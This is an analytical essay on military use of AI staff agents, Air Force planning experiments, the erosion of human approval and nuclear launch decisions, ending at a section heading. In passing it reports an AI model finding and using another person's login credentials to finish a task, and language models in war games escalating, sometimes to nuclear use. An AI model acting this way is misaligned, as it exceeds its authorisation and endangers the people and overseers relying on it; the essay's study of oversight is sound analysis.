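The officers on a headquarters staff read reports, work out what the enemy is doing, compare possible responses and write the orders that carry out the commander's choice. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now draft much of what these officers write. A staff agent is a language model connected to other software that lets it search a database, run a simulation or send a message. Whether it only drafts or also acts depends on which tools people connect it to and whether using those tools requires approval.

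### What the Pentagon has fielded

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the American armed forces to become "AI-first". The strategy issued by his department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War (2026), lists seven priority projects. One is GenAI.mil, a website that gives the department's three million staff access to commercial language models. Another is Agent Network, which covers agents for managing battles and supporting commanders' decisions.

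GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and added versions of ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August, according to The Ritz Herald's *War Department Adds ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil Platform*. More than 1.7 million people have used the platform, ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* reports, and the department recommends ChatGPT for document-heavy work such as logistics and administration. Staff can also build their own agents. They made 40,000 in the first week and have since made more than half a million, according to Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page sponsored by Google. The head of the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force says that one agent his team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. Another cut a short incident report from about 20 minutes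 to 90 seconds (MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*).

Thunderforge is an older project whose agents help war planners at the US commands for the Pacific and Europe set up simulations and compare plans. Its main builder, Scale AI, won a $500 million Pentagon contract in May for data analysis and decision support (Gokmen, 2026, *Pentagon awards $500M contract to Meta-backed Scale AI*). *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary, cites independent tests in which planning teams finished analyzing a mission 36% faster, with results at least as good as those of control groups. It doesn't name the testers, and the same figure appears in a Scale AI advertisement, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*. If the figure means 36% less time, a ten-hour analysis would take 6.4 hours.

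The Pentagon had launched Agent Network by late June. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options "within seconds". The department says the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". But Hegseth's strategy set the project's scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the whole sequence from finding a target to striking it. Many smaller actions fall between scanning reports and launching a weapon, such as moving a drone or reserving an aircraft, and the announcement doesn't make clear which of these an agent may take.

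| Project | What the agents do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil | Draft documents and process information | Use, correct or send the result |
| Thunderforge | Set up and run simulations, compare plans | Choose and order a plan |
| Agent Network | Scan data and present options | Decide on every target, according to the Pentagon |

All three are officially decision support, but Scale AI has described something closer to action. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), two of its managers outline an alerting system in which a crude sensor detects something odd and the software immediately sends a better sensor to look. Nobody approves that order, though it only points a camera. The managers also want agents that can "execute complex actions" faster than any human staff.

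### The Air Force's planning experiments

The best public evidence on speed comes from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In these experiments, software teams spend about two weeks building planning tools alongside battle managers, who direct aircraft and match them to tasks. The battle managers work through simulated fights without the tools and then with them.

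| Experiment | Task | Teams | People alone | With software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide which actions are possible, permitted and desirable | 4 companies, 1 military | Baseline time not given | Decisions 7 times faster, 3 times as many valid solutions |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match a weapon to a target | 6 companies, 1 military | 3 plans in 16 minutes | 10 plans in 8 seconds |
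| DASH 3, September 2025 | Build a full plan around the strike | 6 companies, 1 military | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans valid | Under 1 minute, 97% valid for the best tool |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | 6 companies, 1 military | 50–60 minutes per task | 5 or 6 tasks in the same time |

Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the first experiment, said the software's errors were "on par with human error" (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). The battle managers always did the unaided run first, and the second scenario was similar to the first, so some of the improvement with the software may have come from practice.

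Officials have given several figures for the speed of DASH 2. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the software was about 400 times faster than people, which matches the times per plan of 320 seconds for people and 0.8 seconds for the software. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Colonel John Ohlund, who later led the series, said recommendations were 16 times faster. He didn't explain how this was measured, but his figure is probably more useful if it includes the time people took to use the results.

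Many of the fast plans were wrong. Ohlund said that the software's error rates were similar to people's, and that about 70% of one company's recommendations were valid. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude said that a tool might, for example, propose a weapon with an infrared seeker without accounting for cloud over the target. He expected a person would have to check such plans "for the foreseeable future".

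The machines outscored people in DASH 3, but the comparison favoured them. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Ohlund said the organisers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and had put the participants under stress. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, which people partly forgot. The company with the 97% score had cleaned up the data and translated the written guidance for its software beforehand. The Air Force also compared the best of several tools with the typical human result, and it hasn't published a comparable score for the best human team.

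The Air Force wrote the scenarios and judged the plans. Its 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on the operators (Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*). The published accounts omit the number of plans scored, the scoring rules, the companies' names, and which tools used language models. Some probably did, since Ohlund said his team had watched for hallucinations, false statements that such models can invent, and had seen none in DASH 3 (Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*).

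Ohlund said that none of the DASH 3 tools was ready for operational use, and that generating a plan is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. If the other 12 steps also took 19 minutes each, the process would take just over four hours, and cutting one step to a minute would shorten it by 7%.

In its 2026 MASH experiment, the Air Force linked several steps by passing the output of one company's tool to the next. Errors can accumulate in such a chain. If each of three tools is right 97% of the time and their errors are independent, the final plan is right 91% of the time. At 70% each, the figure falls to 34%. A battle manager who checks each stage can stop an early error from spreading, but the checks take time. The published result, five or six tasks in the time of one, is one captain's estimate, and Ohlund said that analysis of the data was "ongoing" (DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space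 Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*). Another DASH experiment followed in July 2026. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no speeds or error rates for it, but quotes an officer who says that the Air Force designed the framework to move successful tools onto classified networks.

### Where speed puts pressure on a staff

A language model that takes between 8 seconds and a minute to produce a plan is too slow for the fights in which armed forces have most clearly stopped requiring human approval.

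| Situation | Time available | Is the model fast enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Gun defending a ship against a missile 2 km away | 2–7 seconds | No |
| Captain facing a slower sea-skimming missile | 46 seconds | Barely, with little time left to read the answer |
| Officer deciding on a mobile launcher about to leave | 4 minutes | Yes |
| Battle manager in the Air Force experiments | 16–60 minutes | Yes |
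| Staff preparing a normal cycle of air sorties | 72 hours | Yes |

The pressure on staff agents comes from the table's lower rows, where both a model and a person can comfortably meet the deadline. Keeping the person there adds much less delay than one might expect from the headline speeds. Suppose people need 19 minutes to draft a plan and 5 to review it. Software that drafts it in one minute cuts the total from 24 minutes to 6, and dropping the review as well cuts it to one. Automating only the drafting therefore saves 18 of the possible 23 minutes.

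Supporters of autonomy could answer that a rival without reviewers would still finish six plans in the time it takes to finish one with review. That matters in a contest of pure software, but most military plans involve moving people or equipment. If an aircraft needs an hour to reach its target, the side with reviewers takes 66 minutes and its rival takes 61, so the review adds about 8%.

Tadross and Jonker argue that American war plans take two years to write, but that in a war with China "we may not even have two days". This is a good case for drafting faster, but it gives little reason to remove the reviewer, because two days is 576 times as long as a five-minute review.

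### How drafts could turn into actions

Approval could still disappear gradually, without anyone deciding to abolish it. This would probably begin when software produces more drafts than anyone can read, as the Air Force has already seen. In DASH 2, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At ten seconds per solution, one person would need almost 17 hours to read one company's output. The software also ranks its solutions, so a battle manager could read only the top three for each problem and finish in ten minutes. The manager would then be choosing from only the 1% of solutions that the software ranked highest.

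Next, reviewers might approve low-risk items in bulk. The clearest evidence that people do this comes from civilian programmers. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) found that new users of the company's coding agent let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they had moved from approving towards supervising. Programmers can usually undo a mistake, and they chose this arrangement themselves, so a headquarters might behave differently. But staff who have approved 500 sensible requests for satellite images will be tempted to stop reading new ones before approving them.

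Such trust may not carry over when the model is replaced, because a good record with one model is weaker evidence about the next, which may make different mistakes. Hegseth's strategy calls for the newest models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release. A careful headquarters would go back to individual approvals after each update and lose much of the time it had hoped to save.

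Approval could then become the default, so that an item goes ahead unless someone objects. Such a veto window would have the weaknesses that Patriot crews showed in 2003. For staff agents this remains a prediction, which appears in the Pentagon's revised targeting instructions, and Tadross and Jonker use the heading "From 'In the Loop' to 'On the Loop'". Colonel Teina Stallings-Lilly of the Space Force has said that her department is moving beyond simple decision support (Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*), but officers in the same experiment said that people keep the final tactical decision. No public evidence shows an American headquarters agent treating silence as consent for a strike.

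In the last stage, also a prediction, people would see only the items that the software flags. Suppose a system handles 1,000 items a day and gets 30 wrong. It flags 50 items as doubtful, including 20 of the errors. Staff correct all 20 and conclude that the system works well, because the other 10 errors are among the 950 items that nobody opened. If staff also checked 100 of the unopened items at random each day, they would find about one error a day. They could then estimate the real error rate within a few weeks, but they would still miss most of the unflagged errors.

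Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that approval can also lose its value when a series of small actions leads to serious harm, though each looks harmless. An agent might send a drone to watch a building, reserve an aircraft and clear the airspace, all under routine permissions. By the time the strike request reaches an officer, everything is in place, and refusing would waste the preparation. Oktenli's argument is about design and isn't based on observing a headquarters.

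Oktenli's remedy is to put the permission check outside the model, where an enemy who misleads the model can't change it, and to make the system stop if approval doesn't arrive in time. That rule would suit most staff work, since an unapproved plan usually just waits, but a ship under missile attack could sink if its system stopped. Oktenli would let agents gather data or reposition themselves freely but require a person's consent for lethal or irreversible steps.

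### Rivals, volume and broken communications

Hegseth's main argument for moving fast is competition. His strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that a model may do something its users did not intend. He estimates neither risk. An agent that misreads orders can also slow a force down, because people have to find and repair the damage.

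The number of drones is a better argument for autonomy. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that attacking one target with a small piloted drone in Ukraine takes three to six people. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month and coordinates them through Delta, battle-management software that shares maps, video and positions. A staff can't plan separate routes and airspace for so many aircraft by hand. Software could assign these automatically while a person still approved each target, so the number of drones is a stronger reason to automate coordination than to automate the choice of whom to attack.

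CSIS expects that such software will "soon" select targets and order strikes without an operator. It wants American policy to treat the software as an autonomous weapon, because the current policy makes people think of the drone or missile instead. This correction is sensible, because an ordinary missile needs no autonomy if a program chooses its target and sends it the coordinates.

The remaining argument is that if jamming cuts a unit off from headquarters, an agent with the unit could continue under the commander's last instructions. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, compare this with mission command, in which a commander sets the aim and the acceptable risk and lets subordinates decide how to achieve the aim. They think people should increasingly command machines this way instead of controlling each step. But they answer "Yes and No" to whether machines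 can meet several of the principles on which mission command depends. A cut-off unit also usually still has an officer who can approve the agent's proposals. Only a unit with no people in it loses human approval altogether.

### Errors and simulated crises

*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites HalluLens, a test in which leading models invented answers to roughly 27–85% of short factual questions. This is weak evidence about a staff agent that looks up answers in a checked database, as the DASH 3 tools did, and newer models may do better. Kane and Chaudhry's concern about testing is stronger, because Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office by about half in 2025 and the department now relies heavily on suppliers' own evaluations. They also wrote that the Pentagon had missed its July deadline for demonstrating the priority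 projects and had said nothing about their status. The claim about status overlooks the announcement of Agent Network, but that announcement contains no test results.

Another worry, raised by simulated crises, is that a model may recommend escalation even when its facts are right. In a 2024 study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models each play eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models often made the same choices as the experts, but they could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario strongly affected their choices.

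In February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, by having them lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, although all-out nuclear war was rare. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when a game had a deadline. A staff agent that passes its tests in calm conditions might therefore give different advice in a crisis.

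These models were playing national leaders in a game, and some may have acted as if nothing real was at stake. A staff agent has a narrower job and works for officers who can reject its advice. The games are therefore poor evidence of how often a real headquarters would escalate. But they suggest that having an officer approve the final choice is not enough protection, because if the model tends to be aggressive, the officer may just pick the mildest of five aggressive options.

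Agents also sometimes take actions that nobody authorized. Anthropic's February 2026 safety report on Claude Opus 4.6 describes the model finding and using another person's login credentials to finish a task.

Legal responsibility is simpler in principle, because a commander can't delegate the duty to verify a target to software. But Oktenli argues that, in practice, a commander may be responsible for the consequences of an action that finished before anyone could intervene. The officer who set up the agent months earlier may have known nothing about the particular target, and the officer on duty may never have seen it.

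### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies that supply the models could refuse to let them act without approval. Anthropic tried, insisting on keeping limits that barred the military from using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. But in his January strategy, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days.

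Anthropic and the Pentagon were closer on autonomous weapons than their quarrel suggested. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February that such weapons might one day prove necessary, but that current models were not reliable enough to run them. The Pentagon said it did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but it rejected a private company's right to set the rule. That objection is reasonable, since voters can't remove a company's managers. But as Kane and Chaudhry point out, it would be stronger if the Pentagon could test what it buys.

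When Anthropic refused to drop the limits, the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk, a label that can shut a firm out of defence work. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the Pentagon's actions against the company as "unprecedented" and "coercive". Anthropic sued in two federal courts on 9 March. According to the blog essay *Hallucinating the Firing Solution* (2026), a judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's ban on Claude, but an appeals court in Washington left the supply chain label in force during the case.

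The Pentagon had depended on Anthropic more than its threats implied. Claude was the only leading model authorised for the Pentagon's most secret networks, and Central Command used it through Maven in the campaign against Iran. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department raised the number of authorised suppliers from one to eight on 1 May. In June, a presidential memorandum directed the government to end contracts with companies that restrict how it may use their technology.

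OpenAI had signed its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February. According to the wording it published, the military may not use the company's models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon could loosen this limit by rewriting its policy.

Anthropic refused the Pentagon and suffered serious harm for it, but the Pentagon could still buy similar models elsewhere. A supplier's limit would bind the military only if every company with a good enough model kept to it, and under the June memorandum the first company to break it would benefit. Even a limit that every company accepted might not cover the gradual change described above. Under a contract that forbids fully autonomous weapons, a headquarters agent's proposals could still go ahead after ten minutes without a reply. Because an officer is assigned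 to watch the agent, both the customer and the supplier could call that human control.

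## Nuclear launch decisions

A president who learns of an incoming nuclear attack may have only minutes to decide whether to fire back, and the decision could kill millions of people. Yet no nuclear-armed state is known to let a machine order a launch. This makes nuclear weapons the hardest case for the claim that short deadlines lead militaries to take people out of decisions. They also test the premise that the side that waits loses, because governments have spent heavily to ensure that they can wait without losing.

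### From launch to the last moment for an order

Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for American nuclear missiles, set out the likely sequence of a Russian attack on the United States in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019).

| Minutes after Russia launches | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the heat of the missiles' exhaust |
| 4 | Warning crews report how confident they are that the threat is real |
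| 4–9 | Officials reach the president and whichever advisers they can find |
| 9–10 | The head of US Strategic Command describes the threat and the options |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates while ground radars confirm the attack |
| 17–22 | The president proves his or her identity, the Pentagon sends the order, and launch crews check it |
| 22–27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos |
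| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |

To save the land-based missiles, the president has to give the order early enough for all of them to leave before the first warheads arrive. If those warheads arrive after 27 minutes, the president has

*27 − 10 (detection and briefing) − 5 (sending and checking the order) − 5 (launches) = 7 minutes*

If the missiles take 30 minutes to arrive, the president has ten to decide. Other estimates range more widely, from two or three minutes at best in Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* to at most twelve in a brief from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a group that works to reduce nuclear risks. The time left depends heavily on how long officials take to rule out a false alarm and get the president on the line. A four-minute delay in either step would cut Blair's estimate of seven minutes to three.

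Missiles from submarines near the coast could arrive in 15 minutes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. On that timeline, the president would have to give the order within five minutes, before hearing the briefing, so no human decision could save the silos under attack.

The president alone decides whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service (2024) quotes the generals who would join the emergency call as saying that they advise and communicate, but don't have launch authority. Blair notes that some advisers fail to join the call in time during exercises, and that those who do join say nothing unless the president asks for their views.

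### Why launch on warning creates the deadline

Launch on warning means firing after sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. A president can always refuse this option. The decision has a deadline because the incoming warheads would destroy some of the weapons the president could have fired.

Congress ordered a study of this problem, and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, carried it out. The resulting report, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), explains that the time pressure comes mostly from the land-based missiles. Submarines on patrol are very hard to find, and bombers can take off without being committed to an attack, but missiles in silos can't move, so they must be launched or risk being destroyed.

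Letting a computer order the launch would help little in Blair's timeline, because the land-based missiles already launch in time. An automatic order at minute 10 would launch them several minutes earlier without saving any more of them. It would help against the 15-minute attack, but an error would be far worse than with a ship's gun, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

Even when a person makes the decision, the practice has long had critics inside the US government. A Carter administration critique, published by the National Security Archive (2019), accepted that a president could decide to retaliate within minutes but argued that he shouldn't have to.

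Chambers and colleagues nonetheless recommend keeping the option. They argue that an enemy who expects to destroy the silos may be more tempted to strike first, and that the possibility of a rapid launch makes such an attack harder to plan. They also note that American administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch on warning.

The disagreement is mainly about how likely a mistake is. In 1979, someone loaded a test scenario into the American warning system, which then showed a Soviet attack. A faulty computer chip caused a similar alarm in 1980. Chambers and colleagues are somewhat reassured that people recognised every past false warning before it reached a presidential launch decision. That is good evidence that the checks usually work, but a few dozen years without a disaster can't show that the yearly risk is negligible. Errors can also occur later in the sequence. Blair says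 he knows of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly passed on a practice launch order as a real one.

### Forces that can wait

A government that can retaliate after absorbing an attack doesn't have to decide on the basis of a warning. In Blair's timeline, American submarines begin firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, after the first Russian warheads have landed. Suppose an attack destroys every American silo, but eight submarines at sea each carry 20 missiles with four warheads apiece. The president would still have 640 warheads, and deliberating for another hour would not reduce that number.

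The Soviet Union reached a similar conclusion in a different way. It considered launch on warning in the late 1960s but chose instead to prepare for retaliation after an attack, according to Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025). It put missiles in hardened silos and later deployed some on mobile launchers. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15% of the mobile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

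Britain keeps at least one nuclear-armed submarine at sea at all times. Each prime minister writes a letter telling its commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. This decision is also made in advance, but a human commander has to carry it out, and must first establish that the government is gone.

Even with survivable weapons, a president who expects to die or to lose contact with the submarines may feel compelled to act at once, so Chambers and colleagues also want sturdier communications. Some states are also not content to wait until an attack lands. China long planned to absorb a first strike, but the Pentagon's annual reports describe it as developing the ability to launch on warning. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed a nuclear response to reliable data on a missile launch, although Podvig suspects that this wording may be meant partly to keep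 an attacker guessing.

### Perimeter

Soviet leaders worried that an American attack might kill them before they could order retaliation, so they built Perimeter, a backup command system that Western writers often call the Dead Hand. It became operational in the mid-1980s and could launch command rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

People had to act at both ends of the process. First, during a suspected attack, the national leadership would send a preliminary command that connected the launch system and authorised a reserve command post to act under certain conditions. Then the duty officers in the reserve post, deep underground, would take over if those conditions were met. David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the late Cold War arms race, described their checklist in an interview with Daily Kos (2009):

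1. Had someone switched the system on?
2. Had the officers lost all contact with the Kremlin and the military commanders?
3. Did seismic and other sensors show nuclear explosions on Soviet territory?

If all three answers were yes, the officers could launch the command rockets. It is unclear how free they were to refuse.

Some Soviet designers wanted to remove these officers. Viktor Surikov, a missile specialist, told an American interviewer in 1993 that his team had designed a trigger that would launch the command rockets when it sensed light, radiation and seismic shock. He said Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the head of the General Staff, rejected it on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin, and nobody built it. But nine months earlier, Korobushin had told the same interviewer that such a system existed and was kept switched off until a crisis. Both interviews appear in *Soviet Intentions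 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995).

On balance, the evidence supports Surikov. In *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009), another general, Andrian Danilevich, recalls that the Soviets stopped work on automatic triggers because they considered them too dangerous and unreliable. Podvig also cites Soviet documents indicating that the idea lacked support among the leadership, and concludes that the system never operated without a person.

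Perimeter automated a good deal, but it reduced the need for haste because a leader who trusted it could wait for proof of an attack, knowing that someone would be able to retaliate even if the leader died. Ryabikhin (2019) reports in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* that a Russian general confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service. Ryabikhin also mentions a claim that it runs on artificial intelligence, but describes this as unconfirmed.

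### The false alarm of September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, a computer at a Soviet satellite control centre reported a missile launch from the United States, and a few minutes later several more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the officer in charge. His crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong, but the satellite's visual picture did not confirm a launch. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false.

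He doubted the computer's warning because he thought a real American attack would involve far more than the five missiles on the screen, and he knew the satellite system was new and unreliable. According to Russia Matters, ground radars had also detected nothing, and the satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missile exhaust.

Popular accounts, such as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Man Who Saved the World*, say that Petrov may have prevented a nuclear war. Podvig doubts that war was so close. The computer had already sent its alarm up the chain automatically, and at least three higher command centres would have assessed it. Even if all of them had believed it, he argues, the leadership would at most have sent the preliminary command and then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

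Korobushin, who had been responsible for the missile force's control systems, gave a contrary account of Soviet plans in his interview. He said that the aim was to launch as soon as the Soviets detected an attack. But he also said that they did not treat a satellite warning as confirmed until radar had tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before impact. Sending the order took 13 seconds and readying the missiles took 60, which would have left the leaders almost 13 minutes to decide. In September 1983 there were no missiles for the radars to track. Both men's accounts therefore imply that a launch would have required another check after the satellite alarm Petrov saw, though Podvig acknowledges in an article for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm.

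People also rejected false warnings and orders from their equipment in less famous Soviet incidents. In 1978, a radar commander showing off his computer to a visiting official ran a training programme without telling headquarters. The programme sent a false warning of a Chinese attack to the General Staff, and officers cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent some 30 missile command centres an order to go on combat alert, and only one obeyed.

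### What governments have promised

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That year, it made a similar commitment with Britain and France in a paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

China followed in November 2024, when presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru. They "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary made the same point. The understanding does not provide for inspections or penalties, and Russia was not part of it.

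The American, British and French commitments cover actions that inform the decision, which should include identifying an attack, while the understanding with China mentions only the decision itself. Under that narrower wording, a state could let software detect an attack, judge it genuine and recommend a response, as long as a leader gave the order.

American law is also fairly weak. In the defence act for 2025, Congress only stated a national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. A 2023 bill that would have banned spending on nuclear launches by autonomous systems did not pass. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, but the two largest nuclear powers, the United States and Russia, voted against it.

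### How software could narrow the decision

Governments disclose little about how they use AI in nuclear warning, but the Soviet system shows that automation can weaken the human role well before the launch order. Ryabikhin writes that its designers wanted to involve operators as little as possible. They argued that experts had written and tested the algorithm, while an operator had less training and might be emotional. The system set the threat level automatically, and an operator who disagreed could only send an objection separately. The designers later removed the operators' visual channel, the kind of evidence that had helped Petrov reject the alarm.

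More reliable software could make such objections rarer. Podvig thinks operators' low opinion of the Soviet equipment helped prevent disaster, because they treated odd signals as faults. The experiments on automation bias suggest that officers whose system had been right for 20 years might be much less suspicious.

They would still have reason for doubt, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose that a warning system never misses an attack and produces one convincing false alarm every 30 years, or about once in 11,000 days. If *a* is the chance of an attack on a given day and *f* the chance of a false alarm, the chance that an alarm is real is roughly

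*a ÷ (a + f)*

| Situation | Assumed chance of an attack that day | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 1 in 10 million | 0.1% |
| Ordinary day, with a tenth as many false alarms | 1 in 10 million | 1% |
| Severe crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 92% |

The political situation changes the answer far more than a tenfold improvement in the sensors. Petrov reasoned this way when he judged a surprise attack unlikely. A president shown only "high confidence" on a display would not see how much the answer depends on the political situation, and software that accounted for it would need an estimate of *a*, which nobody can measure.

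If software drafted the president's options, it could also narrow the decision, for example by offering three ways to retaliate and leaving out the option of waiting. Some language models have already favoured escalation in simulated crises. The president would formally be free to refuse all three options, but in Blair's timeline hears them in about a minute and would have little time to think of another.

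The same tools could also give a president more time to decide. If software cut detection and briefing from ten minutes to six, the president would have 11 minutes instead of seven. Chambers and colleagues recommend clearer displays for this reason, and say that the process should not push a president towards a decision. But in the severe crisis in the table, an alarm would still have an 8% chance of being false, and four more minutes with the same data might not reveal the error. Waiting to see whether anything explodes would reveal it, but a president can take that risk only if enough weapons, and the means to command them, would survive an attack.

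## Whether a faster rival forces the other side to follow

Allen, Husain and Hegseth all warn against the United States moving slowly while its rivals speed up. But a fast rival forces armed forces to drop human approval only if dropping it is the better choice, either whatever the rival does or at least after the rival has dropped it. A simple model from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows when this is true.

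### Two sides, two choices

Suppose that two rivals, A and B, each decide whether to keep or drop the approval step for some kind of fight. If both keep it, each scores zero. Four quantities determine the other results:

- *g* is what a side gains by being faster than a rival that waits for approval.
- *l* is what a side loses by waiting when its rival doesn't.
- *c* is the cost of the extra accidents to a side that drops approval alone.
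- *d* is the cost to each side if both drop approval. It is usually higher than *c*, because each side's machines can react to the other's mistakes.

A side that drops approval alone therefore scores *g − c*, and its rival scores *−l*. If both drop it, each scores *−d*. With *g* and *l* at 6, *c* at 2 and *d* at 3, the results are as follows, with A's score first:

| | B keeps approval | B drops approval |
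|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | 0, 0 | −6, +4 |
| A drops approval | +4, −6 | −3, −3 |

A does better by dropping approval whether B keeps it (4 instead of 0) or drops it (−3 instead of −6). B faces the same choice, so both drop approval and score −3, although both would have scored 0 by keeping it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it fits the claim that rivals leave each other no choice.

Now suppose that accidents are much more costly, with *c* at 8 and *d* at 10:

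| | B keeps approval | B drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | 0, 0 | −6, −2 |
| A drops approval | −2, −6 | −10, −10 |

Here A does better by keeping approval in both cases. If B drops it anyway, A suffers, but would suffer more by copying B.

There is also a case in which each side should do whatever it expects the other to do. Suppose that *g* is 6, *c* is 7, *d* is 8 and *l* is 12. Neither side wants to drop approval first, because that would score −1, but a side whose rival has dropped it would rather score −8 than −12. If A thinks there is a chance *q* that B has dropped approval, A should keep it only when

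*12q < 1 + 7q, or q < 20%*

In this case, a modest suspicion about the rival is enough to start the race.

Which of these cases applies to a mission depends on how much the time saved changes the result of the fight and how much harm accidents do. If an aircraft needs an hour to reach its target, a five-minute review changes little, so *g* and *l* are small. The harm from accidents depends on how often the machine errs, what an error destroys and how many errors an approver would have caught. If the approver would have agreed with the machine, as the Patriot crew did with the Tornado, removing the approval step causes no additional accident.

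Armed forces can also reduce *l* without copying the rival. Nuclear-armed states did this by putting missiles on submarines, which let them wait.

### Horowitz on the fear of losing quickly

In a 2019 article, "When Speed Kills", Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, examined how autonomous weapons could affect deterrence and crises. He returns to the nuclear side of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026). He worries that governments may come to fear losing a conventional war so quickly that they would have no time for a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They might then adopt launch on warning, or give commanders advance authority to launch. Time pressure also makes people rely on snap judgements.

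Speed is also risky for the faster side. In a seminar summarised in NTI's *Risky Business*, Horowitz pointed out that fighting at machine speed can bring a quicker defeat as well as a quicker victory.

In the model, a government that fears a quick defeat believes *l* is large. Horowitz expects that belief to depend on how confident the government is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. The more confident it is, the less likely it is to automate in dangerous ways.

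He also gives reasons to doubt that competition will push armed forces into reckless automation. "Militaries want their systems to work," he writes, and a warning system trained on simulated attacks is hard to test. Leaders also dislike giving up control over escalation. These reasons are persuasive for nuclear weapons but less so for cheap drones. An army that loses little when one drone fails can accept software that often makes mistakes, as Russia appears to have done near Zaporizhzhia.

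According to Horowitz, people tend to overrate a new technology at first and may later trust it less than it deserves. A government that overrates the technology could underestimate *c* and stop requiring approval when it would be better off keeping that requirement. Horowitz acknowledges that there is too little evidence to say how AI will affect nuclear stability.

### RAND's game with thinking machines

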